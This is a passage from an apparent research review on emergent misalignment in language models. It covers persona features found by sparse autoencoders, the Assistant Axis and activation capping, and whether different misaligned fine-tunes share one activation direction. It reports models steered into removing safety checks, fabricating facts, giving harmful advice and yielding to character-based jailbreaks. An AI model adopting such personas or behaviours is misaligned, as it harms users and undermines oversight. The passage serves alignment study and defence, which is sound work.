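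Feature 10 can give early warning of problems that a standard evaluation misses. It is more ambiguous as evidence that the model has taken on a character. Steering with feature 10, the toxic persona feature, made GPT-4o more likely to remove safety checks and make up facts, but not to pretend that it had used tools. A separate feature for deception did make that more likely. And if feature 10 can be active in a model that passes the main test, finding it active doesn't show that the model has taken on the toxic character. The model may represent that character too weakly to affect its answers, even though researchers can detect it.

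### The helpful assistant

All ten features above rose during fine-tuning. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses the same autoencoder to examine features that fell. Steering with some of the thousand features that fell most made misaligned fine-tuned models behave well again. Of the ten with the strongest effect, seven concern advice, explanations or answers in question-and-answer texts. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and formal documents.

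Feature −1, whose activation fell the most, was the most effective at restoring good behaviour. Adding it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned fine-tune while keeping incoherence below 1%. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona". In web text, it is most active on instructional and explanatory passages. In conversations, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and is slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in users' messages. It is therefore more clearly linked to a particular speaker than feature 10, which is also active on offensive passages that users supply.

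Suppressing the assistant persona does not make the model malicious, however. Subtracting feature −1 from the original GPT-4o made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", according to the model that compared them, and many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to cause misalignment. OpenAI concludes that toxic and sarcastic features drive misbehaviour while assistant features protect against it.

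If a single internal state replaced one character with another, we would expect assistant features to fall as toxic ones rose. Bad-advice training could also cause these two changes separately, since the training data contain less of the assistant's usual careful advice and more of what a malicious speaker would write. The post reports average changes in the features, which either process would produce.

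### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from characters and looked for the directions that separate them. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and hive. The models answered 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

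Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that only 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component had much the same meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay almost at the consultant end of this component and somewhere in the middle of the others.

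Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary assistant answers minus the average of the role vectors. Steering away from the assistant end made models more willing to give themselves human names and birthplaces, and at high strengths some began to write mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made jailbreaks less likely to succeed when they ask for a harmful character. The same steering in base models produced more completions about supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant, so the axis seems to build on a kind of person that models learn about during pretraining.

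The axis measures distance from the assistant but does not identify which other character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model that has just played the demon is more likely to answer a harmful question with harmful content. Across 2,750 role-playing openings, a model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52. Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant seems to make a harmful character possible without making the model adopt one, much as subtracting OpenAI's assistant feature led to whimsy.

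A model's position on the axis also changes readily with the conversation. It stays near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, and moves away when users describe emotional distress or press the model about its own nature. The content of the latest user message predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but barely predicted how far it would move from the previous one. This suggests that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. These were ordinary chat models, and narrow fine-tuning may fix the position more firmly, but the axis itself does not behave like a lasting disposition.

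Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit such drift. If h is an activation, v the axis and τ a minimum allowed projection, their method, activation capping, replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 3. An activation with projection 1 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so capping adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. An activation with projection 5 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and stays unchanged. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to character jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. This result shows that distance from the assistant contributes to those harmful answers, but capping doesn't require anyone to represent the harmful character.

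### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, looked for features like those found in GPT-4o in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice. They found features for fictional villains, sadism and manipulation, but also for sarcasm, scams and nonsense. With the nonsense feature added, Llama advised a user who wanted quick money to fold a paper clip 17 times and open a rift to an ice cream parlour. In Llama, the chosen features rose more after training on bad medical advice than on good, but they also rose surprisingly far after good advice, so part of the increase was unrelated to misalignment. Ablating all ten chosen features in each model significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

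Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by comparing each misaligned fine-tune with a model trained on good answers in the same field, so that changes from the field itself cancel out. They tested Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models on medical, legal and security data, with misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had no evident connection to alignment and tracked things like the structure of a conversation. The rest covered jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell, in line with OpenAI's result for GPT-4o.

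Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features for steering, mainly by their descriptions, and 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned while keeping it coherent. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. It resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Randomly chosen features from the same top 200 had almost no effect in the three smaller models, where each feature's best misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less, against 2% to 5% for the features chosen for steering. The descriptions are therefore informative, but Vetter and colleagues looked for descriptions of jailbreaks, malice and mockery, so it is unsurprising that most of the successful features have them.

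Other features that caused misalignment when used for steering do not obviously belong to a single villainous persona. The three strongest in Gemma 2 9B produced grandiose declarations of power, strict pronouncements on how men and women should behave, and calls for collective action. The strongest in Llama was a feature for propagandistic praise. In Gemma 3, features for an informal style and for sarcastic asides also caused some misalignment, at about 11%. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature's activation rose did not predict its effect when used for steering.

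### From web texts to the assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues take feature 10's activity on web texts about dubious people as evidence that fine-tuning moves a model towards character types it learned before it became an assistant. Vetter and colleagues tested this idea more directly by running their models on a million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they selected the thousand documents on which the feature was most active on average.

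The top documents for some features included fiction about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and stories in which someone justifies violence as self-defence. The top documents for sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only an ironic or mocking tone. For some of these features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents. The villain features seem tied to a kind of person or story, and the sarcasm features to a way of writing. This does not prove that those documents taught the models the features, because the developers have not published their training data and Vetter and colleagues used a public collection instead.

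Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents. For 21 of the 23 features, training on the matching texts raised the feature's activity, which confirms that the search found relevant material. But human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after the researchers selected the best texts and added a suitable user request to each. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new requests and answers based on the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar synthetic data based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

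So both the content and something about the form of the examples matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of creating a new one. Training on a villain's speech can lead a model to represent a villain without linking that villain to the assistant. An answer in the assistant's turn supplies that link. The experiment can't establish this, because the synthetic answers differ from the web texts in style as well as format, and human-written texts caused a lot of incoherence. It still identifies a gap in the first premise, because a feature may represent a villain without indicating who the villain is.

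### Telling a character from a tone

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give the clearest reason to worry about tone. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let a be an activation, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's direction and g the gradient, which records how the model's error on that answer changes as the activation changes. Replacing the feature's value with its average increases the error by roughly

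−(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

For example, if g·d is −0.2 and the activation lies 3 units above average along d, the estimate is 0.6, which means the feature was making the answer more likely.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared good and bad answers to the same prompts for each of two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on wrong health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first for both. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tried. The feature is most active on heated political writing, and it makes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable" more likely. They call it "provocative". Over-the-top language is a simpler description of it than "agitator", which someone who expected to find characters might have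 chosen.

The "opposite" feature that Arditi and Chen found in Llama is another that could be mistaken for a persona feature. It is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play AntiGPT, a character who does the reverse of whatever ChatGPT would do, but it is also active on ordinary texts about opposites and antonyms.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to individuate minds in language models, proposes that persona directions are "gateway features", single directions that give access to many behaviours already encoded in the weights. Even if this is right, the first premise remains in doubt, because a direction could give access to many behaviours without representing a character. The provocative feature, for example, gives access to two quite different kinds of bad behaviour, and it may do so only by changing the model's tone.

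Separating these possibilities requires texts in which character, tone, genre and subject vary independently. The table below gives four invented examples and the activity we would expect from four kinds of feature.

| Text | Malicious speaker | Abrasive tone | Fiction | Violent subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A courteous adviser writes to a widow to talk her into an investment he knows is worthless | High | Low | Low | Low |
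| A kind nurse swears while giving sound advice | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A fairy tale about a generous baker | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A historian's sober account of a massacre | Low | Low | Low | High |

Steering can help test whether a feature represents a malicious character or an abrasive tone. If it represents a malicious character, adding it to the model's activations should still lead to harmful advice when the user insists on a polite, factual answer. If it represents an abrasive tone, that instruction should remove most of its effect.

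In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran related controls on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They tested the model in three settings, where it answered as itself, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote a story. To avoid features that merely respond to wording, they discarded many that stopped activating when they rephrased the instruction, such as from "You are" to "Respond as". They then steered with each remaining feature in all three settings. Some features made the tone more formal or more childlike. Others introduced a topic, such as animals or teaching, and a few made other speakers act like an AI assistant.

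Each role was a combination of features. Poppy the dog, for example, combined features for dogs, young children and, in a later layer, heavy sensory description. Poppy also kept many of the assistant's features. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the answers from the assistant and from every role, whereas features for the assistant's traits were almost absent from characters in stories. None of these roles is a villain, and all of them come from prompts, so a villainous character learned in fine-tuning might work differently. If it is built the same way, researchers should expect a combination of toxic, sarcastic and assistant features rather than a single direction for the whole character.

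Danilov and colleagues also found that a feature's effect in steering can be a poor guide to where the model uses it. Adding one feature made the model step out of a story and comment, as an assistant, on how to write it. That effect would mark it as an assistant feature, but it was naturally active only at the start of requests for stories.

If characters are combinations of features, we need to know whether a misaligned fine-tuned model has the same combination in every context. Average signatures like those of Wang and colleagues cannot show this. Suppose one model's toxic persona and satire features both have activation 2 on every question. In another model, the toxic persona feature is at 4 and the satire feature at 0 on medical questions, and the reverse on questions about money. Over equal numbers of medical and money questions, both features average 2 in both models. Yet the first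 model is a sarcastic villain throughout, while the second switches between villain and satirist depending on the topic.

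## Whether different fine-tunes use the same direction

The second premise in the argument for a unified character is that different fine-tunes and contexts use the same direction. Most of the evidence concerns fine-tunes. Researchers train several copies of one model, each on a different set of bad data, then find a direction in each copy and compute the cosine similarity between these directions. Published values range from slightly below zero to about 0.9.

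Low similarity between the fine-tunes' directions would undermine the argument that a single representation causes the misbehaviour in every fine-tune. Each fine-tune could still have its own unified character.

### The 2025 claim of convergence

Soligo, Turner and colleagues claimed in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that different fine-tunes use the same direction. They computed difference-of-means directions for models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets. According to Nadaf, who reviews their results, the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Li and colleagues, who dispute the claim, also describe the similarities as mostly above 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so the directions were close but not identical.

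Removing one fine-tune's direction from models trained on different data, with different LoRA set-ups, eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

All of these models were LoRA fine-tunes of the same released model, so the result concerns changes to a common starting point. Soligo and colleagues suggested that the direction already mattered in that model before fine-tuning, but they had extracted it from models that were already misaligned, so this was a hypothesis. They also warned that finding one effective direction does not rule out a representation with several dimensions.

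### A common subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested the hypothesis by looking for a common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as giving "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer each time and subtracted one average from the other.

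The answer is identical, token for token, in both cases, so the difference reflects the prompt's description of the writer rather than the content of the answer. An ordinary difference of means does not hold the answer constant in this way.

For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf did this with 12 questions at 24 layers, which gives 288 difference vectors. The four directions that best account for a domain's vectors form its rank-4 subspace.

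Comparing subspaces requires an extension of cosine similarity. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. For two subspaces of rank k, Nadaf's measure is the average squared cosine of these angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

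A floor and a wall, for example, share the line where they meet and are otherwise at right angles. Their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so their overlap is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Two random subspaces of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

The four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times the chance level. Overlap was lowest between medicine and code (0.479) and highest between finance and sports (0.545), so code shares the common structure almost as much as the other domains do. However, the typical principal angle was about 45 degrees, so the subspaces are related but not identical.

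Nadaf also built subspaces for style from descriptions such as formal against casual. These overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, as expected, since formality looks much the same in medicine and in code. The persona structure is mostly distinct from style. Nadaf combined the four persona subspaces into one of rank 8, did the same for style, and found an overlap of 0.182 between the two, so about 82% of the persona structure lies outside the style structure. Chance would give 0.0016, so the two are still related, and a reckless writer probably has a somewhat different style.

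This is good evidence that the original model represents reckless writers in similar ways across four domains. But the descriptions all fill the same sentence template, so some of the overlap may come from similar wording. The structure also has an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction Lu and colleagues defined for ordinary assistant behaviour, so part of what the domains share may be distance from that behaviour. The experiment includes no misaligned fine-tunes, so it shows that a common structure was available to them but doesn't establish that they use it.

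### Fine-tunes on three kinds of advice

Nadaf studied published LoRA models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Nadaf measured how each model's activations had shifted from the original model's, removed a component common to the shifts, and computed how closely the remainders agreed. The index of agreement was 0.90 overall and between 0.84 and 0.94 at each of 24 layers.

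The agreement between models should be compared with a null, the value expected if they had nothing relevant in common. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions would give about 0.014. Nadaf instead put random LoRA additions, matched to the real ones, through the same calculation and got 0.11. This is the fairer null because it includes the agreement that the processing alone produces. The real models are still far above it.

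But random additions to the weights are not trained on any text. All three datasets consist of answers to people seeking advice, so models trained on good advice of the same kind might also shift in similar directions. A null made from such models would show how much of the 0.90 has to do with harm, but it would be hard to build because the financial and sports datasets have no matched versions with good advice.

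Haseeb and Tahir found that three of the advice fine-tunes share some of the attention heads that contribute most to their directions, so the agreement between advice fine-tunes extends beyond the directions themselves.

### Advice and code

Li and colleagues compared fine-tunes on a wider range of data. Their datasets included harmful advice, insecure code and unpopular tastes, such as the assistant saying it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on unpopular tastes can also produce emergent misalignment, although nothing in the data is harmful.

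They then rewrote some of the data in another format. In the code version of the tastes dataset, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence about recorder solos. They did the same with the bad medical advice. The table gives the average cosine over all layers, with the range.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
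|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
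| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row agrees with the 2025 claim, but the second shows that the claim does not hold in general. The Qwen rows are the most informative because they separate format from content. The direction for harmful medical advice is more similar to the one for harmless remarks about music than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. If the direction represented a malicious character, we would expect the two medical directions to be more similar to each other.

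Part of the drop could be noise. The code format also produced about half as much misalignment on average, and a model that rarely misbehaves gives few misaligned answers for estimating a direction. If half the squared length of an estimated direction is noise, a true cosine of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57. But noise pulls cosines towards zero, so it does not easily explain a value of −0.12.

The directions may also differ because the models' answers differ in content. A model trained on code may put code in some of its answers to ordinary questions. If its misaligned answers contain more or less code than its aligned ones, the difference of means will include a component for code that is unrelated to misalignment. Nadaf's method avoids this by holding the text fixed, and the directions it produced for the code and medicine fine-tunes did overlap.

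The two sets of results are compatible. The original model can represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in similar ways, even though fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activations mostly along other directions.

### Whitening

Drake and Eberstadt raise a different objection, which applies even to the high cosines between advice models. Suppose two fine-tunes have the directions (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is

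(10 × 10 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 100/101 = 0.99

Almost all of the 0.99 cosine comes from the first coordinate. Without it, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If the first coordinate is large in nearly every direction that anyone computes in this model, including directions for sentiment or length, then a cosine of 0.99 is very little evidence about misalignment.

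Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activation space so that activations are equally spread out in every direction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives the standard definition. If h is an activation, written as a column, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over many activations, whitening multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2). The cosine between directions u and v then becomes

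uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

When the coordinates vary independently around zero, whitening divides each one by its typical size. Suppose that size is 10 for the first coordinate and 1 for the others. The two directions become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.5. If the first coordinate's typical size is 100, the cosine falls to 0.01. Whitening shrinks a shared coordinate in proportion to how much it generally varies, but doesn't remove it.

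Whitening can also raise the cosine between two vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine of 0. If the first coordinate typically has size 10 and the second has size 1, whitening turns them into (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.98.

Researchers can choose Σ in more than one way. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) computes it from the vectors that turn a model's final state into scores for each possible token, and calls the product uᵀΣ⁻¹v the causal inner product. Drake and Eberstadt also call their whitened measure a "causal metric". The word "causal" can mislead, because a cosine in this metric is a geometric comparison and involves no intervention on the model.

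Drake and Eberstadt extracted directions from versions of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After whitening, the cosine similarity between the code and medical advice directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening reduced the similarity between the financial advice and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04, and between the misalignment directions of the base model and the chat model from about 0.80 to 0.31.

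Drake and Eberstadt showed that these low values were not just noise. Directions estimated from two halves of the same answers were nearly identical, with a reliability of 0.98. They also repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning with different random seeds, and the resulting directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Two fine-tunes on the same data are thus much more alike than any two on different data. All six pairs still had higher cosines than an unrelated direction would, so they conclude that the fine-tunes partly share a subspace but not a single axis.

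The evidence is limited because variation between reruns was measured only for insecure code. The insecure-code direction also came from LoRA, because full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no misalignment, while the other three directions came from full fine-tuning. But if the training method determined the direction, the insecure-code direction should have differed most from the others, and it is instead one of the two most similar directions.

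Whether the raw or the whitened cosine is the better guide depends on how the later layers use the common part of the directions. That part might be large but have no effect on misbehaviour, or it might produce the misbehaviour. A researcher could test this by splitting two directions into a common part and two remainders, then steering with each separately. If the common part alone causes misaligned answers, the high raw cosine is meaningful.

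### Removing another model's direction

Ablating a direction is a more direct test because it shows whether one fine-tune depends on another's direction. Soligo and colleagues removed most of the misalignment from other fine-tunes by ablating their direction. But Drake and Eberstadt found no such reduction when they ablated the insecure-code direction in a medical fine-tune, although ablating the medical model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment.

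Li and colleagues found that removing another fine-tune's direction increased misalignment in an Olmo model. Their medical fine-tune gave 4.48% misaligned answers before any intervention. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

Some geometry helps to explain the first two results. Suppose an activation has a component of length a along the model's own direction, and a researcher removes a different direction whose cosine with it is c. The length that remains along the model's own direction is

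a(1 − c²)

| Cosine between the two directions | Share of the model's own direction that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.27 | 93% |
| −0.04 | 99.8% |

If two fine-tunes' directions have a cosine of 0.8, ablating one fine-tune's direction in the other is enough for a large effect, especially if misbehaviour appears only above a threshold. At a cosine of 0.5, the ablation leaves most of the other fine-tune's direction in place. These figures refer to the raw cosine because ablation uses ordinary projections. Two fine-tunes whose directions have a low whitened cosine can still be affected by ablating each other's directions.

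Removing the code direction leaves the medical direction almost unchanged because their cosine is near −0.04, so the extra misalignment must come from another change in the activations. The medical model's activations may have had a negative projection on the code direction. Ablation would then raise that projection, for example from −3 to 0, which is the same as steering by 3 towards the code model's misaligned answers. Alternatively, a large change in almost any direction might weaken whatever keeps the answers safe.

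Li and colleagues did not include a random direction among their three conditions, so we can't tell these explanations apart. The result shows that this direction can't be used to turn off misalignment in every model, but it doesn't show that the medical and code models represent misalignment in opposite ways.

### How the results fit together

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things against different references.

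| Comparison | Similarity | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains in the original model (Nadaf) | 0.513, subspace overlap | 0.00078 by chance |
| Medical, financial and sports fine-tunes (Nadaf) | 0.90, agreement of shifts | 0.11 for random LoRA additions |
| Medical and financial fine-tunes (Li and colleagues) | 0.77, raw cosine | None |
| Medical and insecure-code fine-tunes (Li and colleagues) | −0.04, raw cosine | None |
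| Fine-tunes on four datasets (Drake and Eberstadt) | 0.03 to 0.27, whitened cosine | 0.75 to 0.84 for reruns |

The choice of data explains much of the disagreement. Both comparisons with high values use harmful advice written as ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues show that these advice datasets also lie close together in the original model's activations, while insecure code lies much further away. A study that uses only advice data will therefore find convergence, which can disappear when code is added. Their results with rewritten datasets suggest that format accounts for much of the difference.

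To test whether two fine-tunes have anything in common, their similarity is compared with chance; to test whether they have the same direction, it is compared with the similarity between reruns. Drake and Eberstadt's 0.27 is above chance but below the level for reruns.

The metric matters most for the three advice datasets, where Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 and Drake and Eberstadt report whitened cosines of 0.04 to 0.12. Both results can be right, because removing one common component hardly changed Nadaf's figure, but whitening discounts every direction along which activations vary a lot. The models also differ in size and training method, and nobody has computed both measures on the same fine-tunes with the same nulls.

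Drake and Eberstadt still disagree with Li and colleagues about code and medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt find that the directions for these two are the closest pair, while Li and colleagues find them almost perpendicular. Whitening could explain the difference, since it can raise a cosine similarity as well as lower it. The training format could also explain it, because Drake and Eberstadt put all their data into one plain-text template. The difference between Qwen and Olmo is a third possible explanation.

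A draft on LessWrong by Hunter suggests that fine-tunes can have different directions even when they are all trained on advice datasets. Hunter compared steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors from two medical fine-tunes, trained by different people, had a cosine similarity of 0.853, and those from the financial and sports fine-tunes had a cosine similarity of 0.746. But the medical pair had weak or negative cosine similarities with the financial and sports pair. The vectors from the other two models, one trained on helpful answers full of profanity and the other on malicious data, formed a third group, at about 100 degrees to the medical one.

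Hunter concludes that there are several independent mechanisms. The evidence for the third group is weaker than it looks because Hunter trained both models in it, while other people trained the other four. Differences in training may explain some of the separation. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component, which contradicts its results. The split among the advice models is harder to dismiss and may mean that convergence depends on the model family.

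Hunter's steering results also show that a low cosine similarity between two directions does not rule out similar effects on behaviour. Vectors from the profanity and malicious models were 57–64% effective, on Hunter's measure, at changing the behaviour of the advice models, despite being nearly perpendicular to the medical vectors. Vectors from the advice models were only 12–15% effective on the profanity and malicious models. Different directions can produce similar behaviour if later layers respond to both, which is consistent with Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering vectors.

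The second premise therefore holds only in a narrow form. When the same model is fine-tuned on different sets of harmful advice in similar formats, its activations often shift in similar raw directions. The broader claim, that one direction underlies emergent misalignment regardless of the training data, is false for at least some models.

### Model families with different activation spaces

Cosine similarity cannot be used to directly compare a direction in a Qwen model with one in a Llama model. The cosine is undefined if their residual streams have different widths, and it is meaningless even if the widths match, because a given coordinate in one model has no connection to the same coordinate in the other.

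One solution is to learn a map between the two spaces by running both models on the same prompts and finding the matrix that best predicts the second model's activations from the first's. Suppose that whenever the first model has the activation (a, b), the second has (b, a, 0). The map swaps the two coordinates and adds a zero, so the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the first model becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) in the second. The models share the direction in this sense if the mapped version does in the second model what the original does in the first.

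Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the insecure-code data and found a difference-of-means direction at each model's last layer. For every ordered pair of models, Syed learned a linear map from their activations on 115 prompts, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

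The measure of success was "code spillover", the number of those 115 non-coding prompts that a model answered with code or references to insecure code. Subtracting mapped directions reduced spillover substantially in 6 of the 12 pairs. Qwen's direction, for example, reduced it in Llama from 79 prompts to 33, and Gemma's reduced it in Qwen from 70 to 27.

Those reductions are weaker evidence for a shared direction than they appear, because in all six pairs a random direction of the same size, a perpendicular one, or both had a comparable effect. Each model's own direction, however, clearly outperformed the controls in three of the four families, and Gemma was borderline. Syed concludes that the mapped directions do change behaviour, but probably because the receiving models are sensitive to disturbance in general.

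Transfer also worked only one way for Gemma, whose direction reduced spillover in all three other models, while none of theirs worked in Gemma. When Syed used Qwen's mapped direction to distinguish Gemma's activations before fine-tuning from those after it, it was right only 23% of the time, worse than guessing, although it had done well with fewer prompts. Because there were only 115 prompts and each activation had more than a thousand dimensions, many different maps fit the data about equally well, so transfer could fail because of a poor map even if the models share a direction.

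Spillover is also a limited measure of misalignment, because it counts a harmless Python function in reply to a question about dinner as a failure but misses cruel advice in plain English. Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code as a control and found no detectable shift along the resulting direction. This is surprising because Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning a larger Qwen chat model on secure code moved its activations back towards the base model about as consistently as insecure code did.

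For now, calling a direction "shared" between model families can only mean that each model has its own direction with a similar role. A stronger claim would require evidence that a direction mapped from one model to another reduces harmful answers in the second model more than random directions of the same size do.

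## What adding or removing a direction can prove

A direction can be present in every misaligned fine-tune and still play no part in the misbehaviour. The third premise in the argument for a unified character is that the direction causes it, and researchers test this by steering and ablation. "Causes" can mean four different things here:

- The direction is sufficient at run time if adding it makes a model misbehave.
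- It is necessary at run time if removing it from a finished misaligned fine-tune stops the misbehaviour.
- It is necessary during training if a model that cannot use it while training does not become misaligned.
- It is the normal route if the fine-tune's misbehaviour passes through it when nobody intervenes.

Suppose a model answers harmfully whenever either of two coordinates, u or t, exceeds 2. Adding 4 to u makes the original model harmful, so raising u is sufficient. But if fine-tuning raised only t, u plays no part in the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour, and ablating u won't change it. If fine-tuning raised both, it does act through u, but u still isn't necessary because t is enough by itself. And if a researcher blocks u during training, fine-tuning may raise t instead.

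### Adding the direction to an untouched model

The best evidence for sufficiency at run time comes from Nadaf, who studied the persona subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf saved up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 before fine-tuning any model, so the choice of directions could not depend on how a misaligned model behaves. Nadaf then added the leading direction at each layer to every token's activation in the original model. A dose of 0.30 shifts an activation by 30% of that layer's typical activation length.

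| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any dose up to 0.30. With the tested direction, the rate of misaligned answers falls at 0.50 only because most of the text becomes incoherent, and 87% of the few coherent answers were misaligned. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave 27.7% misaligned answers on the same questions with the same judge, considerably fewer than the model injected with the tested direction at a dose of 0.30.

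Like Wang and colleagues' steering of GPT-4o, this result shows that a model can produce broad misalignment before training on any of the bad data. It doesn't show that fine-tuning works the same way, because steering at three layers with a strength of 0.30 may push the activations much further along the direction than fine-tuning does.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether adding a direction is sufficient to produce misaligned answers. They extracted the direction from one misaligned fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to a second model that shared only its pretraining. Over three training runs, the second model gave 2.83% misaligned answers on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In the run they tested most heavily, the rate was 3.55% with the misalignment direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.38% with a sentiment direction. The misaligned answers were spread over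 all eight test questions.

The effect seems real but small, at roughly 14 extra misaligned answers in every 800. A fourth training run yielded no direction because its model gave only one misaligned answer out of 251, too few to compute one. It is also unclear which models become misaligned when the direction is added. Drake and Eberstadt report that adding it to a base model mainly makes the model incoherent, but in a separate test with recalibrated doses, the base model did become misaligned, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. Whether adding a direction is enough to cause misalignment therefore depends on the receiving model and the dose as well as the direction.

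### Taking the direction out of a finished model

Experiments on an untouched model can't show what a misaligned fine-tune relies on, so Drake and Eberstadt ablated a medical fine-tune's own direction in a band of late layers. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Ablating the fine-tune's direction in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

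When Nadaf ablated the persona subspace in a published fine-tune, misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about a third (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Ablating a random subspace instead gave 28.2%. So in both experiments, the finished models depend partly on the directions.

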